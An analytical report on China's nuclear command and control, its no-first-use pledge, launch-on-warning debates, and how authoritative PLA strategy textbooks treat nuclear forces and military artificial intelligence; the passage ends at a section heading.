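# Nuclear forces and intelligentization in authoritative Chinese military texts

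## China's nuclear forces and the vocabulary of its military writing

China exploded its first nuclear device on October 16, 1964, and announced at the same time that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The weapons belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which comprises all of China's armed services and serves the Chinese Communist Party. The PLA keeps its war plans secret, but it publishes textbooks in which its strategists explain how China would retaliate after a nuclear attack and, in the newer ones, what artificial intelligence will do for commanders. The strategists write for readers who already know the PLA's chain of command and terminology. Both are unfamiliar to most outsiders, and some of the terms have misleading English equivalents.

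### Who commands the missiles

The Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA. It sends orders to the army, navy and air force through regional theater commands, but has commanded the missile force directly since 1967, according to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019). The missile force dates from July 1966 and took on conventional missiles as well in the early 1990s. It was called the Second Artillery until the end of 2015, when it became the Rocket Force. Earlier books use the old name, including the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* (SMS 2013), by the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The navy also has missile submarines, but most of what outsiders know about Chinese nuclear command concerns land-based missiles.

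Cunningham writes that the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of people who lead the party, must authorize both putting nuclear weapons on alert and using them. SMS 2013 likewise places "any scale of nuclear counterstrikes" among the decisions that belong to the highest leadership, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Policy Issues in the 2013 Edition*. Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders have delegated this authority in advance in case an enemy kills them first.

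Xi purged two of the country's top generals, leaving General Zhang Shengmin as the only other member of the Central Military Commission (CMC), ABC News reported on October 29 in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). When a textbook refers to a decision by the CMC, that currently means a decision by Xi and Zhang.

An order probably travels from the CMC to its joint operations center, then to Rocket Force headquarters in Beijing, and on through missile bases and brigades to the launch companies. Headquarters can also send an order directly to a launch company. If an attack has cut every link, officers may carry the order in person.

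A nuclear command-and-control system has to provide both negative control, which prevents anyone from firing a weapon without authority, and positive control, which ensures that the weapon fires when the leadership orders it. China has favored negative control, most clearly by storing its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. The Rocket Force keeps the warheads in a depot tunneled into a mountain in Shaanxi province and releases them only when the leadership raises the alert level. This makes the force easier to destroy in a surprise attack. China probably also has technical locks on its weapons. Cunningham points out that these would have made the separation redundant, yet the leadership kept it. Seven years after Cunningham's account, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, still thought that most warheads were in storage. They estimated that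 about 34 might be on missiles in January 2026, but they call this figure, which rests partly on private remarks by American officials, considerably uncertain.

### No first use and nuclear counterattack

China's 1964 no-first-use pledge is still official policy. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office repeated that China will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promised unconditionally not to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear-weapon states or nuclear-weapon-free zones.

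In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) describe the strategy behind China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China keeps enough nuclear weapons that some would survive a first strike and inflict damage the attacker would find unacceptable, which is meant to deter nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail. They argue that Chinese leaders have never regarded the weapons as a means of fighting or winning a war.

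PLA doctrine contains only one kind of nuclear operation, the nuclear counterattack (*he fanji*, sometimes translated as "counterstrike"). It begins after an enemy has used nuclear weapons against China. PLA planners have provided for several waves of retaliation, large or small, so the counterattack need not be a single massive blow.

*Houfa zhiren* means roughly to gain the upper hand by striking after the enemy has struck. The English version of the 2025 white paper translates it as "striking only after being attacked". The State Council Information Office put the phrase in the passage on defense policy as a whole, well before the part on nuclear weapons. It applies to a clash between ships as much as to a missile war. Readers often confuse it with no first use, which is narrower and firmer because it is a promise about nuclear weapons specifically.

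Neither formula settles what China would do if an enemy attacked its nuclear missiles with conventional weapons. Responding with nuclear weapons would break its no-first-use pledge, but if China held back, it might lose the means to retaliate. Experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in Beijing in 2014 indicated that the government had decided on its response and would not make it public. Some thought nuclear retaliation was possible if the attack did as much harm as a nuclear one, for instance by spreading radiation. Cunningham and Fravel concluded that China tolerates this limited ambiguity because it may deter such an attack. They could not interview planners or operators from the Second Artillery, which would have to carry out the decision, so their evidence comes from strategists and arms control experts.

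### Launch on warning and riding out an attack

An attack could be considered to begin when the enemy's missile leaves its silo, or when its warhead explodes about half an hour later.

Launch on warning means launching after detecting an enemy missile attack but before the warheads explode. A country that rides out an attack retaliates after the explosions with whatever survives. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the U.S. Department of Defense uses the term "early warning counterstrike" for a capability that it believes China is trying to acquire, and describes it as similar to launch on warning.

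According to the department, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars then probably confirm the track while the missile is still thousands of kilometers away. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) put the whole flight from the United States to China at 20 to 30 minutes, so an alert at minute four would leave 16 to 26 minutes before impact. Because a launch order also takes time to carry out, Carnegie estimated that the leadership would have about 15 minutes at most to decide. That estimate is a decade older than the satellite figures, but better satellites cannot lengthen the flight. A submarine-launched missile could arrive sooner.

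| Time after the enemy's launch | Launch on warning | Riding out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Satellites detect the missile | Satellites detect the missile |
| 3–4 minutes | The alert reaches a command center | The alert reaches a command center |
| Up to about 20 minutes | Leaders judge the warning and order a launch | Leaders and missile crews take shelter; nobody launches |
| 20–30 minutes | Enemy warheads explode after China's missiles have left | Enemy warheads explode; sensors confirm a nuclear attack |
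| Afterwards | Leaders decide what to do with any remaining weapons | Surviving leaders order surviving units to retaliate, at a time they choose |

To ride out an attack, a country needs missiles and command posts that can survive it and a reliable way to tell whether the explosions were nuclear. China built a detection network for this purpose in the 1980s. The PLA's official glossary lists the signals that can reveal a nuclear blast, including seismic waves, infrasound, radiation and the electromagnetic pulse. Cunningham describes missile crews who train underground for long periods on rationed food and water, presumably to practice riding out an attack.

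Launch on warning lets a country fire its missiles before an incoming strike destroys them in their silos, but its leaders must act on a sensor reading. U.S. and Soviet warning systems produced false alarms more than once during the Cold War, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that such an alarm could start an unintended nuclear war.

Specialists disagree about whether a country can launch on warning and still keep a promise of no first use. Cunningham and Fravel listed launch on warning as a first-use posture. According to Asia Times's summary of their 2025 report for a U.S. defense agency, David Logan and Philip Saunders argue that it does not formally abandon China's pledge, because China would still be responding to an attack. But they say it stretches the pledge in practice by leaving leaders less time to decide. Chinese strategists have argued over the same point. If the warning were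 false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons and would start a nuclear war, even though its leaders believed they were keeping the pledge.

None of this establishes that China has changed its policy. In 2019 Cunningham wrote that the missile force did not keep a launch-on-warning alert in peacetime. She expected the satellites needed for one to take about another decade, but they came sooner. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) treats an end to no first use as possible but not necessarily the most likely course.

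### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA writers divide modern military technology into three stages, with names that are as awkward in English as they look.

Mechanization means equipping forces with engines and machines, such as trucks that carry missiles. China's older DF-5 missile burns liquid fuel, and an enemy could destroy it while its crew was still fueling it. The solid-fuel DF-31 rides on a road-mobile launcher that can drive away and hide.

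Informatization means building forces around networks, sensors and data. Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, the PLA came to see information systems as the link between all its equipment, services and commanders, according to *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper*, a commentary from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry. The missile force started earlier. By about 1998, all its units had a command network through which an officer in Beijing could watch live video of a distant brigade preparing a launch, consult maps, weather data and intelligence, and send the order.

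The PLA calls this an "automated" command system. The system automates the passing of messages, though readers thinking of artificial intelligence can easily misread the word. In a test in October 1985, a commander made the decisions and spoke the instructions, and an early version of the system transmitted them using a Chinese-character microcomputer.

Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) is the application of artificial intelligence and autonomy across weapons, command and support. China's 2015 defense white paper described war as evolving toward informatization, and the 2019 edition added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". On an informatized missile force network, for example, officers look at tracks on a screen and work out what they are. On an intelligentized network, a program trained on satellite and radar data would identify the tracks as missiles rather than a space launch,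 determine that they are heading for the silo fields, and list possible responses in order of preference.

### A tool that advises and a tool that acts

The imaginary program could stop after giving its assessment to the CMC and leave the decision to people. PLA writers use the term "intelligentized command" for this kind of help with assessing a situation, planning, deciding and issuing orders. Alternatively, the program could raise the alert level and transmit the launch order without human approval. Most real software would fall between these two cases. For example, a program that reroutes an order around a destroyed relay station acts on its own, but it does not decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

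China's rules on nuclear authority seem to rule out software that launches weapons on its own, since they reserve the decision for the top leadership. They apply much less to software that advises those leaders. The 2025 white paper promises that units will comply strictly with the CMC's orders, but that commitment doesn't cover how the CMC decides what to order. Advice can carry great weight when time is short. A leader who has 15 minutes to decide and a screen that reads "attack, high confidence" has few ways to check the warning, while a leader who plans to ride out the attack can wait for seismic evidence of detonations. Advisory software could therefore matter more under a policy of launching on warning than under one of riding out an attack.

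It is hard to tell from outside how far any nuclear-armed state has brought artificial intelligence into its nuclear command systems, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls this an area of growing uncertainty. For China, published texts are among the few sources open to outsiders, and they vary greatly in authority, from textbooks that carry an academy's name to articles in which an officer speaks only for himself. What have the PLA's institutions written about artificial intelligence and nuclear command, and how much have individuals added?

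## Which Chinese military texts carry authority

The documents that bind PLA commanders come from the CMC, and outsiders can read almost none of them. The most important are the military strategic guidelines, which amount to China's formal military strategy. They set out what kind of war the PLA should prepare for and where it is most likely to fight. The CMC updates them from time to time and has not published them in recent years. It also issues regulations on how to fight, including the Outline of Joint Operations, which it put into force on a trial basis in November 2020. The defense ministry announced these newer rules on November 26, but the text is secret, so outsiders have to guess at most of their contents.

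Everything else is at some distance from those orders. How far depends mainly on who approved a text and for whom.

| Kind of text | Who approves it | Who reads it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMC guidelines and regulations | The CMC | Commanders and their staffs | What the PLA must do, though outsiders often learn only that the document exists |
| Government white papers | The State Council Information Office, for the government | Foreign governments and the public | What China has publicly committed itself to |
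| Strategy books by the PLA's academy and university | The institution that compiles them | Senior officers and officer-students | What the PLA teaches about strategy at a given date |
| Internal campaign manuals | The service or school that compiles them | Officers who plan and run operations | How the PLA taught officers to carry out an operation at that date |
| Unsigned editorials in the *PLA Daily* | The newspaper, which answers to the CMC | The whole force | The party's current line and its approved wording |
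| Signed articles | The journal's editors | Officers and specialists | What one officer thinks and what editors will print |
| Private books | The publisher | Anyone who buys them | What the author thinks |

This ranking is rough because the best source depends on the question. A white paper is better evidence on no first use than any textbook, because the government addresses it to other states and would face consequences for going back on it. But an old campaign manual is more useful for learning how a missile brigade receives a launch order, which a white paper will not cover.

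The manuals are dated. The missile force compiled its manual in 2004, for internal circulation. The *Science of Campaigns*, a more general work on operations below the level of a whole war, last appeared in 2006. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the U.S. National Defense University, notes in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* that foreign analysts have often cited it anyway. He thought the 2020 outline might prompt a new edition.

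Editorials are much more current. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations into two members of the CMC, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and the *PLA Daily* accused them of having "severely trampled on" the system that gives Xi ultimate authority over the military. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) points out that the authorities did not explicitly accuse the two of taking bribes, as they had with officers in earlier cases. Such close reading makes sense when the party has approved the wording. It is useful for understanding politics but reveals little about nuclear procedure.

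An officer's own publications are harder to weigh, even when the officer is important. Xiao Tianliang was the chief editor of the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* (SMS 2020), the newer of the two main strategy books. According to Cunningham's 2025 book *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, he argued in a 2006 lecture that China could not use nuclear weapons in a war to prevent Taiwan's independence. The statement is clear, and Xiao later ran a university for generals, but he was speaking only for himself.

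*CV of Xiao Tianliang* (2023), from UPNM, Malaysia's defense university, lists *Research on War Control*, *Military Diplomacy of New China* and *Strategy* among his books. *Strategy* is probably the textbook (*Zhanlüe xue*, literally "the study of strategy"). A team wrote that textbook, but a reader relying on the CV alone could easily take it for one man's opinions.

Individuals may contradict each other on purpose. In SMS 2013, the older of the two main books, PLA strategists write that speaking with one voice can often strengthen deterrence, but that results are sometimes better "when different things are said by different people", as translated in the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*. A threatening article by a serving colonel might therefore be the colonel's own view or a message that someone senior wanted foreigners to read, and outsiders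 usually can't tell which.

### Two institutions, one title

The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) is the PLA's main research institute for military theory. The National Defense University (NDU) trains commanders who hold the rank of senior colonel (one step below major general) or higher. Each publishes a book titled *Zhanlüe xue*, and English translators call both *The Science of Military Strategy*.

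| Year | AMS | NDU |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | New edition | |
| 1999 | | New edition |
| 2001 | New edition (English translation in 2005) | |
| 2013 | New edition (SMS 2013) | |
| 2015 | | New edition |
| 2017 | | Revision of the 2015 book |
| 2020 | | Further revision (SMS 2020) |

SMS 2020 therefore descends from NDU's 2015 book, not from SMS 2013. General accounts often mistakenly list the 1987, 2001, 2013 and 2020 books as a single series. English readers get little warning of this, because the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published the 2013 and 2020 translations in one series. Its pages for *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)* and the 2020 *In Their Own Words* translation have nearly identical introductions, though the 2020 page does name NDU as the publisher. The Federation of American Scientists described the 2013 book as the first revision since 2001, which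 is correct only for the AMS editions.

Treating the AMS and NDU editions of SMS as one series causes the most trouble when dating a change in nuclear thinking. Suppose AMS's SMS 2013 discusses a nuclear question at length and NDU's SMS 2020 omits it. The PLA may have changed its mind in those seven years, or NDU may never have thought the question suitable for its students. In the second case, NDU's 2015 edition would omit it too, only two years after the AMS book. Comparing NDU's 2017 and 2020 texts is much more reliable, since the same university revised the same book under the same chief editor.

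The two institutions also organized the writing of their books differently. Major General Shou Xiaosong led 35 AMS scholars in writing SMS 2013. At NDU, one to three specialists wrote each chapter of SMS 2020, and a small drafting team under Xiao, then the university's deputy commandant, coordinated the work.

It is unclear whether AMS will publish another edition of SMS. PLA contacts suggested to Wuthnow that NDU may now be responsible for strategy and AMS for the lower levels of warfare. If they were right, SMS 2013 is the last AMS edition, and AMS may not update its nuclear chapter.

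### One sentence from the 2020 textbook

NDU's SMS 2020 says in chapter 10, on war planning, that "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent". ("Informationized" is Wuthnow's translation of a word that others translate as "informatized", and a local war is one with limited aims in a limited area.) The sentence describes a trend in warfare, which does not prove that the PLA is handing its wars over to artificial intelligence.

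A Chinese military text's authority depends first on who issued it. The National Defense University can decide what its students learn, but only the Central Military Commission can order commanders to change how they fight. Statements in the university's texts are therefore teaching material and do not bind commanders.

Besides Xiao, the drafting team included Major General Lou Yaoliang, deputy director of NDU's National Security College, and two professors from its strategy research office, Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao. Wuthnow found that the book reads as a coherent whole rather than a collection of loosely related essays, so the team seems to have edited it substantially. The sentence is therefore more than the opinion of a single enthusiast. Nobody outside China knows whether anyone at the CMC read the chapter before NDU published it.

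The sentence was written for Chinese officers, which makes it more credible than if it had appeared in a book for foreigners. AMS's press in Beijing published the 2001 edition in English as *The science of military strategy* (2005), with a 25-page Chinese-English glossary, and its editors must have known that foreign officers would study it. By contrast, the U.S. Air Force institute produced the English text of SMS 2020 with translation software. But NDU published the Chinese original openly, so its writers could expect some foreign readers too.

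It also matters how often the PLA has repeated the point. The passage was new in 2020, so it cannot count as long-settled teaching, although NDU had already mentioned intelligentization elsewhere in 2017. In the postscript to SMS 2020, the editors give the shift from informatization to intelligentization as a reason for revising the book, and the government's 2019 white paper had already indicated the same shift. NDU and the government are not independent sources, since both probably followed the same party guidance, but that guidance is what an outsider is trying to learn about.

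The last check is the grammar. "Are becoming" describes a trend in warfare and does not mean that the PLA has intelligentized weapons or has decided to buy them. In the navy chapter, NDU's strategists write of the need to make progress on "intelligentized equipment", which suggests that the navy does not yet have it. A "should" in these books normally indicates a similar gap, while a "may" only raises a possibility.

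How much a passage reveals about Chinese military thinking depends partly on whose forces it describes. Wuthnow observes that NDU wrote much of chapter 10 in a style that would suit any country's armed forces. The chapter's section on wartime political work, however, refers expressly to "our military's operations". A general statement about what strategists ought to consider is weak evidence of what the CMC has considered.

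The sentence shows that in 2020 NDU was teaching senior officers that artificial intelligence had visibly begun to enter the kind of war they were preparing for. It does not indicate what the PLA had in service, and it does not mention nuclear weapons.

### How much weight the books can bear

Foreign specialists rely heavily on these books but disagree on what to call them. The China Aerospace Studies Institute describes SMS 2020 as "a capstone document" on China's current military strategy. Wuthnow prefers "doctrinal teaching materials" and says the books are not doctrine as such. Fravel, who has researched China's nuclear strategy with Cunningham, similarly says the AMS editions are not official policy, strategy or doctrine, but he considers them an important place to start because many of the PLA's leading strategists wrote them together.

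Joe McReynolds, then an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, put more trust in these texts because of how the PLA writes them. Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army textbooks Science of Campaigns 2006 and Science of Strategy* (2015) quotes his argument that a survey of the whole of strategy cannot leave out network warfare, and that the drafting process ensures that readers get "something approaching an authoritative consensus within the PLA".

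That reasoning applies only partly to nuclear weapons. A survey of strategy must cover them, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes a specialist's finding that AMS gave them far more space in 2013 than in 2001. But a consensus can reflect only what its participants know, and states share nuclear war plans with very few people. The strategists at AMS and NDU surely know more than the foreigners who interview them, but they may not know what the Rocket Force's planners know, so a passage they all agreed on could still be out of date or incomplete.

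There is better evidence that the writers had seen at least some secret documents. Wuthnow thinks it likely that NDU's team had access to the strategic guidelines and based some of its judgments on them. The editors confirm in the 2020 postscript that new guidelines were one reason for the revision. A main judgment behind any set of guidelines is the "basic operational form", the dominant way of fighting to which the PLA must adapt. NDU gave this as "integrated joint operations" in 2017 and as "multi-domain integrated joint operations" in 2020. The newer form adds close coordination across land, sea, air, space, computer networks, the electromagnetic spectrum and people's thinking. The CMC has not published the guidelines, so a textbook for officers is one of the few places where outsiders could learn of the change.

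The books also lag behind the guidelines, by many years according to Fravel. He reported that the CMC updated the guidelines in 2014, and Wuthnow infers another update some time after the October 2017 party congress. SMS 2013 predates both updates. NDU responded faster with SMS 2020, which it published within three years of the congress, but the CMC issued its trial outline on joint operations about three months later. Officers who studied the new textbook that winter may already have been working under rules it did not describe.

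The PLA uses the books to teach future commanders, and it has good reason to teach them what it believes, because they will tend to fight as they were trained. However, nobody has shown whether or how a given passage affects a war plan. The books are most reliable on principles that NDU or AMS has repeated over several editions, such as retaliation only after a nuclear attack. They are less reliable on technology, because the PLA's technology changes faster than the books are revised. A program's absence from the books is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If neither book describes a program that helps the CMC judge a missile warning, the PLA may not be building one, or it may have left the program out because anyone could buy the books.

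### A dated edition and its missing editor

NDU published editions of its book in 2015, 2017 and 2020. At that pace, another would have appeared by about 2023, but the Institute for the Study of War was still citing the 2020 text in January 2026. A newer edition may exist that foreign analysts have not yet obtained. When the Federation of American Scientists posted a Chinese copy of SMS 2013 online, one specialist welcomed it for the sake of younger colleagues who had not yet had a chance to buy the book in China or Taiwan.

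The chief editor's position is also in doubt. Xiao took his doctorate at NDU in 2000 and stayed to teach, left for a post with the South Sea Fleet in 2007, and returned in 2011. He became the university's president in February 2023. In March 2024, China Daily reported, Xi promoted him to general, the highest active rank. In January 2026 David Tsai, a commentator who has reported arrests before the party admitted to them, claimed that Xi had purged Xiao. The Institute for the Study of War relayed the claim and noted that the party had not announced any action against him.

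A count of the wider purge makes the claim easier to believe. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, concluded that Xi had purged or possibly purged 41 of the 47 officers who were generals in 2022 or reached that rank later. Apart from Zhang Shengmin, who already sits on the CMC, they named only three generals whom Xi could immediately promote to it, and Xiao was not one of them. This does not confirm the claim, because they counted officers as possibly purged when they missed meetings they should have attended, and a university president is not an obvious candidate for the CMC anyway.

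If Xi did remove Xiao, NDU might withdraw the core textbook that carries his name or reissue it under someone else's. Neither step would mean the party had rejected what the book teaches about nuclear weapons. The *PLA Daily* accused Zhang and Liu of political offenses, and the Institute for the Study of War does not link Xiao's reported removal to anything he wrote or edited. But foreigners would be less sure that officers still study the text. SMS 2020 is good evidence of what NDU taught in 2020 but weaker evidence of what it teaches now.

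## What the 2013 Science of Military Strategy says about nuclear forces

SMS 2013, written by strategists at the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), states on page 175 that China can launch its missiles before an enemy's warheads land. Foreign specialists have argued more over the two sentences that make this claim than over anything else in the book's nuclear chapters. The sentences come in the middle of a longer discussion of what nuclear weapons are for, and they are easier to judge in that context.

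Gregory Kulacki, who managed China work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for arms control, translated 21 passages from the book. The group published them, with the Chinese beneath each one, in *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, which accompanies Kulacki's report for American policymakers, *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy* (2015). Michael Chase, a China specialist, discussed the same material in two essays that the Jamestown Foundation published in 2015, and described the section on the missile force more fully.

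Chase found no major change in nuclear policy or strategy between the 2001 and 2013 editions, but he did find a new section on using nuclear weapons in "actual combat" (*shizhan*). He cautioned against reading that heading as a sign that China planned disarming strikes on enemy missiles. AMS strategists included the topic because most nuclear powers refuse to rule out first use and because a conventional war could escalate.

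### What the weapons are for

On page 172, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says China aims to prevent enemy countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it. It limits the threat of retaliation to nuclear-armed countries and to their nuclear actions, stating that China's deterrent "will not be used to deter non-nuclear enemy military activity". It also repeats that China would use nuclear weapons only after an enemy had used them.

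The restriction to nuclear actions is the most surprising of these. An older manual for the missile force had suggested that China might put its nuclear forces on alert if the United States used conventional weapons to bomb targets such as large dams or nuclear power plants. Kulacki thought page 172 might mean that the PLA had dropped the idea. In his translation, the scope of deterrence becomes "progressively more focused", which partly led him to this reading because it implied to him that the scope had once been broader. But the Chinese word he translated as "progressively", *jinyibu*, means "further". The passage has just limited deterrence to nuclear-armed states, so the word may only mean that this second limit narrows it again. The passage is therefore weak evidence of a change in plans.

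The section on the missile force also fits awkwardly with the limit on page 172. According to Chase's second essay for the Jamestown Foundation, the 2013 Science of Military Strategy says on pages 228 and 229 that nuclear deterrence "plays a primary role in the containment of large-scale warfare". Large-scale warfare includes conventional war. Both statements can be true if the weapons have this effect without any threat from China, because a country planning to invade would have to consider that the war might turn nuclear, whatever Beijing had promised. The book does describe the "latent influence" that nuclear weapons have on an enemy's military activity. Still, an American planner who read both passages could reasonably doubt how strict the limit is.

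Kulacki writes that the "sole purpose" of China's arsenal is to deter nuclear attack and nuclear threats. This is a fair summary of page 172, but on pages 230 and 231 *The Science of Military Strategy* also values the weapons as a mark of China's standing as a major power. A force that exists partly for status has no obvious upper limit on its size, unlike one that needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate.

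On page 173, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* recommends "an appropriate degree of ambiguity" (*shidu mohu*) about China's nuclear strength and about the timing and scale of a counterattack. This especially helps a small force. An attacker who hopes to destroy every Chinese missile has to know how many there are. If it counts 50 when there are 60, ten survive even if the strike destroys every missile it counted. Ambiguity about timing leaves the attacker unsure whether its missiles would hit full silos or empty ones.

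### Choosing targets and stopping the war

AMS's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* divides nuclear targets into military sites and cities. It says on page 175 that attacking military sites has political advantages and helps a country take the initiative, but requires many accurate and powerful weapons. To destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, a country generally has to strike first, because otherwise many of the missiles will already have been launched. The book associates this choice of target with large nuclear powers that have offensive strategies. Attacking cities causes enormous loss of life and shock, and it requires fewer and less capable weapons and less exact timing.

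Kulacki reports a guideline that Chinese retaliation "will target enemy cities, not enemy military capabilities". The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* comes close to this without stating it. It describes military targeting as suited to a kind of country China says it is not, and city targeting as feasible for a small force. But according to Chase, it then calls for "key-point counterstrikes" against targets that would have a major effect on the wider strategic situation. A capital city would qualify, but so might a naval base or a command center. It is therefore reasonable, but not certain, to infer that a force of China's size in 2013 would target cities.

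The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says the missile force and the navy should plan together, since both could lose many of their nuclear weapons in an enemy first strike. Joint planning would keep the surviving weapons from hitting the same target twice or arriving at the wrong time.

On page 176, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says a nuclear counterattack must do damage the enemy cannot bear, while China controls its intensity, pace and range of targets. The aim is not to win a nuclear war but to avoid a continuing exchange. The Chinese term for what should be avoided is *he duigong*, in which two sides attack each other. The Union of Concerned Scientists translates it as "the situation of a nuclear counterattack", which is confusing because the passage is about how to carry out a nuclear counterattack.

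According to Kulacki, a limited but shocking reply is meant to restore the restraint the enemy lost when it used nuclear weapons. He says Chinese strategists expect the exchange to end there. The plan depends on the enemy recognizing restraint in an attack that may have destroyed one of its cities. China would also have to keep some surviving weapons in reserve, as Kulacki says the book advises, to give the enemy a reason to stop.

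### Threats from missile defense and conventional strike

The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* describes a worsening situation, mainly because of the United States (pp. 170–171). It notes that the United States was relying less on nuclear weapons, but presents this as little reassurance. It says the United States could do so because its conventional superiority was growing and it was building a global missile defense system. It adds that the United States was keeping the people, technology and facilities to expand its arsenal quickly if needed.

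The 2013 Science of Military Strategy expresses the most concern about two American programs, missile defense in East Asia and conventional prompt global strike. The second is a plan for non-nuclear weapons that could hit targets anywhere in the world at short notice. The book says that a US attack on China's nuclear missiles with such weapons would put China in a "passive position" and weaken its ability to retaliate.

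The danger comes from combining conventional strikes with missile defense. Suppose China has 50 long-range missiles and conventional strikes destroy 35 of them. China launches the other 15, and American interceptors stop 12, so three reach their targets. An attacker that would never risk being hit by 50 warheads might risk three, and it would not have used a nuclear weapon itself. The losses are invented, but the starting number is realistic, since Chase put the missile force's intercontinental missiles at 50 to 60 in 2015.

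The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* also expresses concern about India's growing arsenal, North Korea's weapons, and the prospect that other countries would press China to join arms control talks as the United States and Russia cut their stockpiles.

The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* recommends that the missile force develop rapid mobile launch to lose fewer missiles on the ground (pp. 232–234). To get more warheads past interceptors, it recommends developing hypersonic glide vehicles, which maneuver on the way to their targets, and putting several warheads on one missile. It also calls for intercontinental missiles to make up a larger share of the force, because the main opponent is far away. It refers to keeping the nuclear force at "a certain scale" but gives no number.

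Chase noticed that these plans closely matched the U.S. Defense Department's account of what China was building, and in his second essay for the Jamestown Foundation he took this as a sign that the strategists were well informed. They may have been, but AMS's researchers could also read the Pentagon's public annual reports, so the match does not prove that they had inside knowledge of the missile force's programs.

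The 2013 Science of Military Strategy says that arms control can prevent nuclear war and save money, and that the large nuclear powers also use it to hold down their rivals (pp. 176–178). It advises China to support arms control but not to act hastily. Because China's arsenal was still comparatively weak, it recommends developing the arsenal first to gain the initiative in later negotiations. This makes sense for a country that expects any treaty to freeze the existing balance, though Kulacki found it paradoxical.

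### The launch passage on page 175

AMS's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says that, under certain conditions, China can launch a nuclear counterattack after it has established that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles at it but before the warheads explode. It adds that doing so is consistent with China's no-first-use policy and would preserve part of its nuclear force. The two published translations differ in important places.

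| Chinese | Union of Concerned Scientists | Jamestown Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 条件具备且必要时 (*tiaojian jubei qie biyao shi*) | "When conditions are prepared and when necessary" | "When conditions are met, and when necessary" |
| 可 (*ke*) | "we can" | "one can" |
| 确实判明 (*queshi panming*) | "confirming" | "clearly determined" |
| 一贯政策 (*yiguan zhengce*) | "guiding policy" | "consistent policy" |
| 更大损失 (*gengda sunshi*) | "great losses" | "greater losses" |

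The Chinese sentence gives no subject for "can", so the translators added "we" and "one". "We can" sounds like a claim about what the PLA is able to do, while "one can" sounds like a general principle. The word *ke*, like the English "can", covers ability, possibility and permission.

Whatever *ke* means, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* attaches several requirements to it. The word *qie* ("and") joins the first two, so China must both have the means to launch early and need to do so. The book does not define "conditions", but the term most likely refers to the early warning, command and rapid response capabilities that it calls for elsewhere. China hardly had these in 2013. Kulacki (2017), in *Chinese Military Strategy*, reports that even four years later its warheads and missiles were under separate commands, and that a Chinese missile engineer told him the existing missiles were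 not designed for continuous alert.

The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* also doesn't explain when an early launch would be "necessary". Presumably it would be necessary against a large attack that threatened to destroy most of China's nuclear force. If an enemy fired a single missile, China could wait for it to land and still have plenty of weapons left to retaliate.

The strictest part of the passage is its requirement that China establish for certain (*queshi panming*) that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles. A satellite can detect the heat of a rocket motor but not the type of warhead the rocket is carrying. If the United States fielded a conventional missile with a flight path similar to a nuclear one's, Chinese officers could be sure that a missile was coming and still not know whether they were allowed to reply. The passage therefore does not solve the problem of conventional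 strikes, which worried the same strategists on page 171. Launching before the attack arrived would help against missile defense, since the interceptors would have more Chinese missiles to stop.

The 2013 Science of Military Strategy allows the use of nuclear weapons only after an enemy "uses" them (p. 172), but it also allows a launch before any explosion (p. 175). These positions are consistent only if firing a nuclear missile counts as using it. AMS's strategists plainly think it does, but they do not argue the point. They also do not discuss false alarms, an omission that both Kulacki and Chase noted with some concern. Chinese scholars whom Chase interviewed in 2014 were less comfortable with launch on warning, and some opposed it because they thought it inconsistent with no first use and potentially destabilizing.

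An early launch would also make it harder to retaliate in the controlled way that the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* describes on the next page, because leaders would have to choose the size of the counterattack from a count of incoming tracks. If they waited, they would know what the enemy had hit and could match their reply to it.

Chase called the passage a new development, which is right if the comparison is with the 2001 edition, but AMS may have considered launch on warning much earlier. An unconfirmed citation places the idea on page 116 of the first edition, which it dates to 1988 instead of the usual 1987. If the citation is accurate, AMS was discussing launch on warning when China had no satellites that could detect a missile launch, so the discussion must have been theoretical. A general who worked on the two earlier editions told Kulacki that the first dealt with concerns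 about the Soviet Union, a neighbor whose thousands of warheads would have given the strategists a good reason to think about launch on warning.

### From a planned alert to a permitted option

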